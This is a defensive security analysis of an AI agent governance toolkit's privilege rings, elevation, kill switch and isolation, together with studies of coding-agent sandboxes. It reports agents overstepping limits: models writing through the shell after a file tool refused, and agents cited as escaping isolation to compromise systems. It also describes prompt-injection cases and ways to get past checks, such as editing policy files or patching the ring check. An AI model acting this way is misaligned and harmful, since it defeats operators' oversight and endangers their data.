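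The Ring 2 fallback is more likely to apply because of an incomplete custom table than because an agent has no assigned ring, since an unassigned agent goes into Ring 3 and gets Ring 3's rate. If an operator writes new rate limits for Rings 0, 1 and 2 but forgets Ring 3, every sandboxed agent would get 20 requests a second instead of 5. The resource limits would still prevent the more serious harm, but the extra requests could overload a service or run up a bill. Ring 3's rate would be a safer fallback and fit better with Microsoft's principle of least privilege by default. Since the specification requires the Ring 2 fallback, operators should list all four rings in any custom table.

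### Why agents in the same ring need separate sessions

Two agents in the same ring have no protection from each other, like two programs in the same Multics ring. Suppose agents A and B are both in Ring 2, and each keeps its instructions in a file called `plan.md`. The ring check compares B's ring with the ring required to write a file. Both are 2 whichever agent's plan B opens, so the check allows B to overwrite A's plan.

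Adding more rings would not protect A's and B's plans from each other, because each would need a permission that the other lacks. Rings are totally ordered, so one of any two permission sets always contains the other. Moving A to a more privileged ring could protect A's files from B, but B's files would still be open to A.

If B reads a web page containing a prompt injection, it could write the attacker's commands into A's plan, and A might follow them as if they were its own notes.

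The toolkit instead separates agents by session, which Microsoft compares to how an operating system isolates processes. Each session has its own working directory, by default a folder inside `/var/agt/sessions`. An agent may use its own session's directory, and may read another session's only with an explicit grant. The toolkit denies all other paths. If nobody has configured isolation for an agent, the toolkit denies every path.

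These rules conflict with some of the file scopes. Ring 1's full scope covers the whole file system, but the session rules deny everything outside the session directories. They would also block a Ring 2 agent from a project folder elsewhere on the machine, even if the agent has a grant for that folder. Microsoft does not specify which rule takes priority. The safer choice is to require both checks to pass, which means a coding agent has to work on a copy of the project inside its session directory.

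### Checking paths

The toolkit has to convert each path to its canonical form, the actual location of the file, before comparing it with the session directory. Suppose agent A works in session `alpha` and asks for this file:

`/var/agt/sessions/alpha/../beta/plan.md`

The toolkit should deny this request because the canonical path is `/var/agt/sessions/beta/plan.md`, which belongs to another session. A check of only the opening characters would allow it, because the path starts with A's own directory and the `..` that refers to the parent folder comes later. Checking canonical paths also catches symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location.

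The comparison also has to use whole folder names. Otherwise an agent in `alpha` could open files in a session called `alpha2`, whose path begins with the same characters. Even a correct check can fail if another program replaces the file with a symbolic link after the check but before the file opens.

### Isolation levels and two agents writing to one path

The specification requires three isolation levels, with names borrowed from databases:

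- Snapshot: an agent sees only its own session's state. This needs the least coordination.
- Read committed: an agent may also read from sessions it has a grant for, but writes only to its own.
- Serializable: the toolkit tracks the order of operations and prevents conflicting ones from running together. This needs the most coordination.

Serializable isolation uses vector clocks, which keep one counter for each agent. Suppose A's write has the counters (1, 0) and B's has (0, 1). Each pair is larger in one position, so neither agent had seen the other's write. If B had read A's version before writing, its counters would be (1, 1), which shows that B's write came later. This level also uses intent locks, which let an agent declare that it is about to read, write or take exclusive control.

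Suppose A writes a plan to run the project's tests. B has read a poisoned page and writes a plan to download a stranger's script. Both name their file `plan.md`. If they share an ordinary folder, B's file overwrites A's, and A may run the script.

Under snapshot isolation in separate sessions, agent A writes to `alpha/plan.md` and agent B writes to `beta/plan.md`. A keeps its own plan and cannot read B's. Under read committed, A may have a grant to read from `beta`. B still cannot change A's file, but A can read the attacker's command in B's plan, so the injection can spread to A.

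If agents A and B are in the same session, they share its directory, so the directory does not separate them. For this case, Microsoft describes a virtual file system that gives each agent its own copy of a file at the same path. Each agent reads, changes and deletes only its own copy, so when B writes to `/workspace/plan.md`, A's version stays as it was. If the agents are supposed to produce one plan, someone then has to combine the copies.

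Agents that must edit a shared file can use locks. While agent A holds a write lock on the session, agent B's request for exclusive control fails. After A releases the lock, B can take it and replace the plan with the attacker's version. Locks therefore prevent accidental collisions but do not protect A from a compromised agent.

Separate directories and file copies also do not protect data outside the file system. If A and B use the same database login, B can still change A's records unless the database or a narrower grant prevents it.

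## Changing rings, delegating and stopping an agent

An agent's ring can change during a task. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.88 has repaired a build and now has to deploy it. Its score puts it in Ring 2, but deployment requires Ring 1 if its descriptor is accurate. A person could deploy the build instead, or the agent could request temporary elevation to Ring 1.

### An elevation request from start to expiry

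Under Microsoft's draft specification, a request names the agent, its session, its current ring, the target ring, a duration and a reason. It also has fields for the agent's trust score and for an attestation, which is a statement from a sponsor who vouches for the request. The toolkit denies the request in any of these cases:

- The target ring is no more privileged than the current one.
- The target is Ring 0.
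- The agent already has an active elevation in the session.
- The trust score is missing or too low.
- The target is Ring 1 and there is no attestation.

The required scores are lower than those for permanent assignment:

| Ring | Permanent assignment | Elevation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.95, with consensus | At least 0.85, with an attestation |
| 2 | Above 0.60 | At least 0.50 |

The agent at 0.88 can therefore have Ring 1 only temporarily, with an attestation. An agent at 0.60 would not qualify even with a sponsor.

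A lower threshold for Ring 1 is defensible, since the sponsor and the time limit both add protection. But elevation to Ring 2 needs no sponsor, and the specification sets no waiting period between requests. An agent with a score of 0.55 could stay in Ring 2 all day by requesting one hour after another. If the effective score is the main score divided by 1,000, a new agent starts at 0.50 and qualifies immediately. This matters most to operators who have lowered the minimum score for joining a session.

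The specification does not define how to verify an attestation, and the trust score arrives as part of the request. The harness should take the score from the registry and check the sponsor's signature itself. Otherwise, an agent controlled by an attacker might be able to supply both the score and the attestation.

Microsoft's tutorials also differ on who the sponsor is. In the kill-switch tutorial, the sponsor is an agent in Ring 0 or Ring 1, while in the sandboxing tutorial's example, the approval token comes from a site reliability engineer, a person who keeps services running. A human sponsor is safer, because a second agent may have read the same poisoned text as the first.

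If the toolkit grants the request, it records an expiry time. The default duration is 5 minutes and the maximum is 1 hour, so the toolkit shortens a two-hour request to one hour. Until the grant expires, the agent counts as a Ring 1 agent. By default, it can then access the whole file system and every network destination, and it gets a new token bucket with Ring 1's limits. In five minutes it could make 100 + 50 × 300 = 15,100 requests.

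A function called `tick()` finds and revokes expired elevations, and the operator's software has to call it regularly. If it runs once a minute, a five-minute elevation can last almost six minutes. If it never runs, the elevation may never end unless the implementation also checks the expiry time at each access.

### Whether the public preview grants requests

As of April 2026, the toolkit's public preview denied every elevation request. Microsoft's package description reserves the feature for an Enterprise Edition.

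It is unclear whether the preview still denies elevation requests. Microsoft's *Releases* describes the rings before version 3.6.0 as stubs, or placeholders, and announces that this version, dated 12 May 2026, enforces real boundaries. The draft specification, which followed five days later, keeps the code for denying a request because of the edition, but only as "reserved for future use". This suggests that Microsoft intends elevation to work without the Enterprise Edition. But no release note up to version 4.1.0, published on 9 June, announces that the preview grants requests, and the package description still mentions the denial.

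An operator can find out by sending a valid request to the installed version. A request for Ring 0 would not work as a test, because the toolkit rejects it before checking the edition.

### Gates and timed elevation

Elevation and a Multics gate both give a caller temporary use of permissions it lacks. A gate limits that use to one call into fixed, trusted code, whereas an elevated agent chooses its own actions until the elevation expires.

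In the deployment example, the agent receives five minutes in Ring 1 and finishes deploying after 40 seconds. It then reads the deployment log, where an attacker has planted an instruction to delete the backups. The agent has 260 seconds of Ring 1 left, so the ring check allows the deletion. The stated reason for the request was deployment, but the ring check does not compare later actions with that reason.

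The harness could revoke the elevation as soon as the deployment succeeds. That would stop this attack, though not one that reaches the agent before it deploys.

Microsoft nicknames elevation "sudo", after the Unix command. Sudo usually runs one named command with an administrator's permissions, while elevation is closer to keeping an administrator's shell open for five minutes.

An operator can build something closer to a gate, such as a `deploy_release` tool that accepts only a release number. The agent stays in Ring 2 while the tool checks that a person has approved that release and then runs fixed deployment code with credentials the agent never sees.

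The specification's rules would still put this tool in Ring 1, because its effect is irreversible. Microsoft's sandboxing tutorial shows how to override the ring for a particular action, which would let Ring 2 agents call the tool. The override is reasonable only if those agents cannot alter the tool's code or the list of approved releases.

### Approving one action instead

Approving specific actions is another narrow alternative to elevation. Microsoft (2026) describes intent-based authorization, in which an agent declares its planned actions and a person or program approves them. The toolkit checks each action as the agent attempts it, then confirms at the end that everything the agent did was in the plan. Deleting the backups was not in the plan, so the check would catch it.

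The operator's policy determines what happens when an agent attempts an unplanned action. A hard block denies the action. A soft block, despite its name, allows it but lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert. A third setting only logs it. For irreversible actions, only the hard block is much use, because the other two settings let the action proceed.

The plan also has to be precise. If a person approves only "deploy", injected text can still affect which version is deployed and to which server, so the approval has to specify both, as in "deploy version 2.1.0 to the staging server". For a script, the approval would have to cover the file's exact contents, because someone could change the file before it runs.

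Exact approval takes a reviewer's time, so it suits rare, irreversible actions better than routine commands. A reviewer can manage one deployment a day, but a coding agent that runs 200 shell commands in an afternoon would generate 200 requests, and the reviewer may start approving them without reading them.

Some products focus on the elevation request itself. Keeper, which sells access-management software, has an *Agentic AI Privilege Elevation Policy* that applies approvals, multi-factor authentication and justification to requests from AI agents. These controls make it harder for an agent to gain privileges unnoticed, but if an approval covers a period of time rather than a single action, the agent in the deployment example could still delete the backups.

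### Demotion

An agent can fall to a less privileged ring without misbehaving, because Microsoft makes an agent's trust score decay when there are no positive signals. At 2 points an hour, an idle agent's score falls from 800 to 600 in 100 hours, so after a week without work the agent would be in Ring 3.

The same thresholds govern promotion and demotion, so an agent near a boundary can switch back and forth. For example, an agent might have a total score of 605, with equal scores in all five dimensions. One bad signal for output quality lowers its total to about 593, which moves it to Ring 3. One perfect signal then raises the total to about 602, which returns it to Ring 2. With the default limits, the agent loses its file access in between, possibly halfway through a change to several files. A lower threshold for demotion than for promotion, such as 0.55 for demotion and 0.60 for promotion,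 would prevent most of this switching.

Elevation can also cancel a demotion. Under Microsoft's specification, an agent with an active elevation operates in its elevated ring, whatever its score. If the agent at 0.88 falls to 0.40 during its five minutes in Ring 1, the toolkit may demote its underlying ring to Ring 3, but the agent keeps Ring 1's permissions until the elevation ends. An agent that falls only to 0.55 can immediately request Ring 2 again without a sponsor. An operator should therefore revoke any active elevation when demoting an agent and refuse its new elevation requests for some time.

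### Delegating to a child agent

An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent, called its child. Without a limit, an agent in Ring 3 could start a child in Ring 1 and have it carry out an action forbidden in Ring 3. The specification therefore prohibits a child from running in a more privileged ring than its parent's effective ring.

Microsoft's kill-switch tutorial is stricter. It places the child one ring further out, so a parent in Ring 2 gets a child in Ring 3. This is safer but awkward for coding, because under the default limits the child cannot open files, so the parent cannot delegate a file edit. An operator might respond by moving the parent to Ring 1, which is riskier than letting both agents work in Ring 2.

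Trust scores need a limit too, because a child could otherwise earn its way past its parent. Microsoft's *Trust ceiling propagation for delegated agents* (2026) gives the example of a parent at 300 whose child starts at the default of 500 and could climb to 1,000. The toolkit now uses the parent's score at the time of delegation as a permanent ceiling for the child:

child's starting score = min(default score, ceiling)

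At each further level of delegation, the new ceiling is the smaller of the parent's ceiling and the one requested. If a parent with a score of 880 delegates to a child, the child starts at 500 and can never exceed 880. If the child then requests a ceiling of 700 for its own child, neither that agent nor any agent below it can exceed 700. Microsoft accepts that a parent with a low score may hold back a capable child.

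Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* applies the limit to the whole task instead. It treats an agent as a single run of one task, and all work in that run has the same capability ceiling and trust level. An attacker therefore gains no extra permissions by starting another agent within the task, but the model also doesn't restrict a child agent that needs fewer permissions than its parent.

### When the parent's elevation ends

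Suppose the agent at 0.88 enters Ring 1 at 10:00 for five minutes and starts a child at 10:04. The specification lets the child run in Ring 1, because that is the parent's effective ring at the time. At 10:05 the parent returns to Ring 2. Microsoft has no rule for what happens to the child. `tick()` revokes elevations, but the child has no elevation, only an ordinary ring, so it could stay in Ring 1 after its parent has left.

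The ordinary demotion check and the tutorial's stricter rule may also help. A new child's score of 0.50 would normally place it in Ring 3, so the demotion check should catch the mismatch if someone runs it. The tutorial's rule would have put the child in Ring 2, the ring its parent returns to. The trust ceiling makes no difference, because elevation does not change the parent's score.

A child can also gain more privilege than its parent by requesting elevation itself. For example, the child of a Ring 3 parent at 0.55 starts at 0.50, which meets the threshold for Ring 2. None of the specification's reasons for denial depends on the parent's ring.

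The toolkit could close both gaps by recalculating the child's ring at every access:

ring used for the child = max(child's own effective ring, parent's current effective ring)

The child would then drop to Ring 2 as soon as its parent did, and to Ring 3 if the parent were demoted again. Multics applied the same rule to pointers.

### Grading ring breaches

Microsoft's sandboxing tutorial grades ring breaches by the gap between the two rings. Its example code kills the agent after a critical breach, but logs and allows the action if the breach is graded a warning.

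Issuing only a warning is a mistake if the decision depends solely on the gap between rings. A Ring 2 agent that attempts an irreversible deployment is only one ring short, so it would get a warning and the deployment would proceed. The specification requires the toolkit to deny the action regardless of the gap, and an operator who copies the example should also deny it.

The kill-switch tutorial instead uses the breach score that also depends on the agent's call rate. Scores of 2, 5, 10 and 20 mark low, medium, high and critical breaches. At 10 or above, a circuit breaker blocks the agent until an operator resets the breaker.

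The two methods can give opposite results. If a quiet Ring 3 agent attempts one Ring 0 action, the first method rates the attempt as critical. The second method, with an expected rate of 10 calls a second, gives it a score of (1 ÷ 60 ÷ 10) × 3 = 0.005 and raises no alert.

With the tutorial's example settings, the breaker cannot trip. The detector stores at most 1,000 calls per agent, so the highest rate it can measure over a 60-second window is about 16.7 calls a second. This limits the score to 1.67 × 3, or about 5. Lowering the expected rate would let the breaker trip, but busy agents would then trigger alerts during ordinary work. The gap between rings is a better guide than the call rate for rare, serious attempts.

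### The kill switch

The kill switch is meant to stop an agent immediately. An operator can trigger it by hand, and the toolkit allows it to be used after a ring breach, repeated rate-limit violations, a change in behaviour, or the end of a session or quarantine period.

The kill switch stops an agent by calling a function (a callback) that the operator has registered. By default, the callback has 5 seconds to finish. If it takes too long, fails with an error or was never registered, the toolkit records `terminated = false` and the agent may keep running. Microsoft nevertheless lists this among the toolkit's fail-closed behaviours, which are supposed to deny access when something goes wrong.

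A second attempt to kill an agent may also fail because the toolkit removes the agent from the kill switch's register after each attempt, successful or not. The operator probably has to register the agent and its callback again before retrying.

Microsoft's kill-switch tutorial could easily mislead an operator about whether an agent has stopped. Its first example presents the agent as terminated even though it registers no callback, and its list of result fields omits the one that records whether the agent actually stopped. A sensible operator would test the kill switch on a harmless agent and confirm through the operating system that its process has ended.

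Even a working callback may leave other programs running. On Linux, ending a process does not by default end the processes it started, so the stranger's script from the build example could keep running after the agent that launched it has stopped. The specification also has no rule for killing an agent's children. If the agent, its scripts and its children all run in one disposable container, a callback that destroys the container stops them all.

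### Quarantine

Quarantine is supposed to isolate a suspect agent without killing it. The agent cannot take new actions, and the toolkit preserves the agent's existing work for an investigation. Quarantine lasts 5 minutes by default, which is short if nobody is available to investigate right away.

The reference implementation records which agents are in quarantine and for how long but, as Microsoft acknowledges, does not restrict what they do. An operator can have the harness check the record before every tool call and refuse calls from quarantined agents. Scripts that are already running would continue, because they do not go through the harness.

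### Undoing completed steps

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave a system in an inconsistent state. To address this, the toolkit uses sagas, sequences of steps that can each have their own undo function. The toolkit calls this undoing "compensation".

In Microsoft's example, an agent opens a request to merge new code, runs the tests, deploys to a staging server and notifies the team. If the deployment fails, the toolkit undoes the completed steps in reverse order, cancelling the test run and then closing the merge request. If an undo function fails, the toolkit passes the saga to a person.

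Compensation may be slow to start. By default, a step can run for 300 seconds, and the toolkit retries it twice, with delays of 1 and 2 seconds. If a step hangs on every attempt, the toolkit therefore waits 903 seconds, or about 15 minutes, before it begins to undo the earlier steps.

When the kill switch stops an agent, the specification recommends handing its unfinished steps to a substitute agent if the operator has registered one, and undoing them if the handover fails. The public preview always undoes them, which Microsoft calls the safe default. Undoing them is the better choice after a prompt injection, because the unfinished steps may be the attacker's and a substitute would complete them.

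Compensation can undo only steps recorded in the saga that have a working undo function. If "run the setup script" is one step, its undo function might uninstall a package, but it would have no record of which other files the stranger's script changed. If the script copied a login key, the operator has to cancel that key and issue a new one.

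## Where the ring check runs

The toolkit applies its rings, resource limits and rate limits when an agent makes a tool call, to decide whether the harness starts a program. Once the program is running, it makes system calls instead, which go to the kernel. Confining the process limits what the program can do for as long as it runs, whatever its code contains.

### One approved call, step by step

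Suppose the agent with a score of 0.97 asks to run the stranger's setup script. The agent is in Ring 1. An accurate descriptor for the script tool marks its effects as irreversible, so the required ring is also 1 and the agent passes the ring check. Ring 1 agents may start processes, and this one has tokens left, so the harness starts the script.

| Step | Request | Where it goes | Does the ring check run? |
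|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call to run `setup.sh` | Harness | Yes |
| 2 | Start a process for the script | Kernel | No |
| 3 | Open the developer's login key | Kernel | No |
| 4 | Connect to the stranger's server and send the key | Kernel | No |
| 5 | Change a file in another project | Kernel | No |
| 6 | Print "setup complete" and exit | Output returns to the harness | No |

The kernel does check steps 3 and 5, but it does so by comparing the account that owns the process with the permissions on the file. The script inherited the developer's account from the harness, so it can access the developer's own files. The kernel has no record that an agent started the script or that the agent was in Ring 1.

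The same limit applies to tools written as Python functions. Microsoft's home page for the toolkit demonstrates `govern()`, which takes a function and returns a guarded version. Each time the agent calls the guarded version, the toolkit evaluates the policy and then either runs the original function or raises an error. If that function launches a program, the policy evaluation has already finished before the program opens any files.

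The audit log has the same gap. It records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what happened afterwards, as Microsoft acknowledges. In this example, the log would contain a permitted call to run `setup.sh` and nothing about the login key.

### Why several rings end up with the same reach

Let A be everything the developer's account may do on the machine, and let P(k) be the permissions that the toolkit gives to ring k. An agent in a ring that can run arbitrary scripts can in practice do anything in

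E(k) = P(k) ∪ A

The toolkit runs under the developer's account, so on that machine P(k) is already part of A. E(k) therefore equals A for every ring that can call the script tool.

If the operator puts the script tool in Ring 2, Rings 0, 1 and 2 all have the same access, and only Ring 3 differs. If the tool is in Ring 1, Ring 1 has the same access as Ring 0, but Ring 2 keeps its narrower limits unless a Ring 2 agent writes to a file that something else later runs.

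For the same reason, Ring 2's list of network destinations restricts only the agent's own network tools. A program run from a shell that the agent starts can connect to any server the account can reach and open files outside the ring's file scope.

Approving commands by name gives partial protection at best. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Christodorescu and colleagues, describes an attack on Claude Code that used `ping`, a command for testing whether another computer responds. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. A prompt injection in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. When the computer looked up that address, the lookup request carried the keys over the network to the attacker.

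### Middleware in the agent's own process

Microsoft's *Architecture*, an overview of the toolkit's design, describes the toolkit's operating-system vocabulary as a metaphor and identifies the Python interpreter as the enforcement boundary. A Microsoft post from May 2026 describes the toolkit's policy checks and audit log as running "in the same process" as the agent. The ring check therefore runs in-process, and Microsoft classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, as opposed to kernel or hardware isolation.

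An earlier post by mosiddi compares a blocked Ring 2 agent to an ordinary program that tries to read the kernel's memory. The comparison is fair for the agent's tool calls, since both attempts fail. But the processor checks every memory access a program makes, while the toolkit checks only the calls that reach it.

For high-security deployments, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container with the middleware inside. The stranger's script can then reach only the files and networks that the operator gave the container, unless it escapes. This protects the developer's machine much better, but it does less for the middleware, which shares the container with the script.

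Microsoft also offers a sidecar, in which the agent and the toolkit run in neighbouring containers and communicate over a local network address. This prevents a script in the agent's container from editing the toolkit's files or memory. But the agent's software still has to send each request to the sidecar, and a script can act without sending one.

| Arrangement | Can a script edit the toolkit's files? | Does the toolkit check the script's system calls? | What limits the script? |
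|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and toolkit under the developer's account | Yes | No | The account's permissions |
| Agent and toolkit in one container | Yes, if its account may write to them | No | The container |
| Toolkit in a sidecar | No, unless the containers share the files | No | The agent's container |

The example configuration in Microsoft's sandboxing tutorial gives the agent's container the address of the toolkit sidecar but no credential for it. A script in that container could send requests to the same address, so an operator should require proof of which program is calling.

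### In-process rings by Anderson's criteria

Anderson required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An in-process ring check does well on all three if the only threat is text that misleads the model, but badly if the threat includes code.

When configured properly, the toolkit's check runs on every tool call that goes through a guarded function. Microsoft's threat model lists ways the check can fail without a visible error. A dashboard can show an agent as governed when no policy is loaded. A rule that blocks `delete_file` misses the same function if someone registers it under another name, such as `cleanup`. Strict mode fixes the naming problem, but no mode covers a script's system calls.

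The ring check is Python code, so a persuasive sentence in a web page cannot change it, though such a sentence can override a rule in the model's instructions. Other code in the same process can change the check, because Python lets any code in a process replace the functions of other modules while they run. A malicious plug-in loaded into the harness could swap the ring check for a function that always returns "allowed", and so could generated code if a tool executes it inside the harness. A script in its own process does not share the harness's memory, but it may be able to edit the files the toolkit loads the next time it starts.

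Nobody can completely analyse everything the ring check's correctness depends on, because that includes any code that could alter the check, such as the interpreter, the agent framework and every package loaded into the process. Size looks like the easiest criterion only when the check is considered alone, since it compares two small integers and Microsoft lists 80 conformance tests for the specification that contains it.

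*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied Anderson's three criteria to eleven types of defence for agents. Rules in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) met none of the criteria, while sandboxes on the host met all of them. Hooks, which intercept tool calls as the toolkit does, fully met the criteria of being non-bypassable and tamper-proof, and partly met that of being verifiable.

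That rating is generous for a hook in a process that can also start a shell. Based on its own experiments, the paper adds that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers.

### Whether Ring 0 is protected from Ring 1

Microsoft's specification bars agents from Ring 0 "through the standard API", but a Ring 1 agent with full file scope can edit the toolkit's settings and policy files if its account has write access to them.

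The toolkit treats an edit to its policy files as an ordinary reversible write, so the call requires only Ring 2. The rule against Ring 0 never applies, because the descriptor classifies the file tool as a whole and has no field for the target file. If an attacker has taken over the agent through prompt injection, the attacker's version of the policies takes effect when the toolkit next loads them.

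The same applies to the toolkit's installed program files, the table of resource limits and any trust scores stored on disk. In Multics terms, each should have a write bracket that ends at ring 0. On a developer's machine, they often all belong to one account.

The audit log is a partial exception, because the specification links its entries in a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. Each entry's fingerprint covers the one before it:

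hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 5 in a log of 200, the entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and the toolkit treats the whole chain as compromised. This check detects an attacker who changes only the entry. But SHA-256 needs no secret key, so an attacker who can rewrite the file can also recompute the fingerprints of entries 5 to 200 in well under a second, and the altered chain then passes verification.

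An operator can detect this by keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agent's account cannot write. The specification makes these copies optional, and Microsoft recommends an external append-only store for anyone who needs evidence of tampering.

Keeping all these files under a separate account would let the kernel deny the edits, provided Ring 1's tools run without administrator rights. This protection would come from the kernel's accounts and would work equally well without the toolkit's rings.

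### How much protection agents have inside them

Microsoft's toolkit is an add-on, and a study by Li and colleagues helps show what popular agents do without it. They looked in current agents for a counterpart to each of the 116 mechanisms in standard operating-system textbooks, using product documentation, source code, published research and their own experiments.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
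|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path avoids | 26 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently enough that the usual reasoning fails | 14 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |

Seven of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact are ordinary functions, such as reading files. The other four are protections, and all of them act at the boundary between the agent and its host. Privilege rings inside the agent are among the missing mechanisms. The user's request, a web page and a downloaded package can all lead to actions with the user's full authority, which is what the paper's title means by ring 0. (To the processor, the agent is still an ordinary program in user mode.)

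The count of 65 is a rough measure because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege rings and depends on how finely the textbooks divide each subject. The paper also covers only the agent itself, so the host's operating system could supply some of the mechanisms counted as missing. For example, an operator who ran each sub-agent under its own account would separate them without changing the agent.

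### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

The experiments give firmer evidence than documentation, which often leaves unclear whether a limit is enforced by code or only by an instruction to the model. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms. They tested Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, all connected to the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol.

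Each run began in a new container with no route to the internet. The researchers used headless mode, in which the agent receives its task on the command line and works without user interaction. They tested the default, edits and bypass permission modes separately.

In scripted runs, a fixed script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls. These runs test only the harness, because the script attempts the action regardless of what a model would choose. In real-model runs, gpt-6.1-sol decided what to do, and the researchers repeated each combination five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container's files and processes rather than relying on the tool's output, and counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

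The table lists which checks held in the tests of files, networks, sub-agents and task control.

| Check | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool blocks writes outside the workspace in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
| Shell blocks the same writes in bypass mode | No | No | No |
| Built-in web tool checks the destination | Yes | Has no such tool | Yes |
| Shell checks the destination | No | No | No |
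| Sub-agent gets fewer permissions than its parent | No | No | No |
| Stopping a task ends its process | No | Yes | Has no stop tool |

In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI used a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asked for approval, so the file results for bypass mode do not show the products' ordinary behaviour.

Gemini CLI's file tool is the clearest example of a check that covers only one route to the file system. The tool refused to write outside the workspace, even when the path contained `..` or a symbolic link. But in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved in these runs, and the model was carrying out its task.

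Network access varied more. The agent reached an internal server in all five runs in Codex CLI and in one of five in Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, the model never tried to reach it. Li and colleagues do not credit Claude Code's harness with that result, because scripted shell commands reached the server there too. They suspect that the products' different instructions and tools led the same model to act differently.

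Sub-agents inherited their parents' permissions in full. The tests covered three products in three modes, with five repetitions of each combination, and in all 45 runs a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. This would satisfy the rule for child agents in Microsoft's specification, but not the stricter rule in the kill-switch tutorial.

Stopping a task was also unreliable. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes, but the identifiers referred to the shell that had launched each program, not the program itself. Codex CLI stopped its task properly by sending an interrupt to the terminal session. A callback registered for Microsoft's kill switch could have the same problem if it relies on a product's own stop command.

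In bypass mode, each agent could also write to its own settings file, which is relevant to Ring 0. Gemini CLI allowed this in edits mode too. The experiment did not test whether the product then adopted the new settings.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model to approve or deny actions, and this kind of check did work in every test. When the researchers made that model return five kinds of faulty reply, including empty replies and dropped connections, both products blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries. The researchers did not try to trick the second model into approving something harmful. They point out that its input includes text controlled by the agent it judges, so an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the second model.

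### How far the experiments can be trusted

Five successes in five runs is weak statistical evidence. For n successes in n runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is

n / (n + 1.96²)

With n = 5, this gives 0.57, so the true rate could be only slightly above half. Li and colleagues therefore report only that no exception occurred. The scripted runs do not have this problem because the harness responds the same way each time.

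All real-model runs used one model, and another might choose different tools or give up after a refusal. Headless mode removes the person who would normally see an approval prompt. Each result comes from one version of a product that its developer updates often.

The larger weakness is that 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on analysis of documentation and design alone. The experimental results matched that analysis for 16 of the 25 tested mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. For the other two, they changed the verdict from missing to degraded.

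If the 84 untested verdicts had the same error rate, 2 in 25, about seven of them would change. Even if all seven left the missing category, 58 mechanisms would remain in it, exactly half of the total. But the researchers chose mechanisms that they could test safely and that the documentation left in doubt, so the tested ones are not a random sample. The error rate among the others could be higher or lower.

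The central finding depends much less on these numbers. If the file tool refuses a scripted write and the shell completes the same write, that is enough to show that the ring check applies to the tool and not to the process.

### The same weakness in general-purpose assistants

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* about a different class of agent, assistants like OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, connects to files, email and calendars, and can install skills written by strangers. Since its release in November 2025, it had accumulated more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

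The case study covered four agents, each the most popular of its type on the code-sharing site GitHub:

- OpenClaw itself, which favours broad functionality.
- IronClaw, which makes security a primary goal.
- Nanobot, which keeps its code small.
- NemoClaw, from Nvidia, which runs an existing agent inside a protected runtime.

All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context and enforced file access control at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. In an operating system, the kernel decides on file access because a program that has read hostile input may already be compromised.

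IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw all lacked a separate privilege level for file checks, despite IronClaw's focus on security, Nanobot's small code base and NemoClaw's protected runtime. This range of agents makes the finding more telling than a list of bugs in one product would be. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities, and that running the agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. They also concluded that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities.

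Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents, arguing that their environments and privilege boundaries are more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt how large that difference is, at least in bypass mode.

### Spreading the reference monitor over several places

The position paper with the `ping` example sets out what a better design would need. Its starting point is to treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a user's program, and to make security depend on a small set of trusted components outside it. That set includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. The paper bases the design on five principles:

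- Least privilege: each component gets only the permissions its task needs.
- Tamper resistance: an attacker cannot take over the trusted components.
- Complete mediation: the reference monitor validates every request that crosses the security boundary.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data does not reach places that should not have it.
- Allowance for human error: the design expects people to misread prompts and write faulty policies.

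An in-process ring check contributes to least privilege, but it does not provide complete mediation once a script can run, and it is not tamper-resistant when the script's account can edit the toolkit.

But the paper allows a reference monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they cover every relevant action and nothing can bypass them. On this view, the toolkit's check can be one of these checkpoints, but the operator then has to confine the running script by other means and keep the toolkit's files out of the script's reach.

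Each checkpoint must also withstand attacks by the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face. A service that an agent can contact, such as the toolkit's sidecar, must handle hostile requests as safely as a kernel handles hostile system calls.

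The paper classifies eleven real attacks by the principles they violated, and complete mediation would not have prevented all of them. Three involved incomplete mediation, while all eleven involved information reaching the wrong place. Rings limit which actions an agent may take, but they cannot express the rule that a program allowed to read a file and use the network must not send that file over the network.

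### What only the application can check

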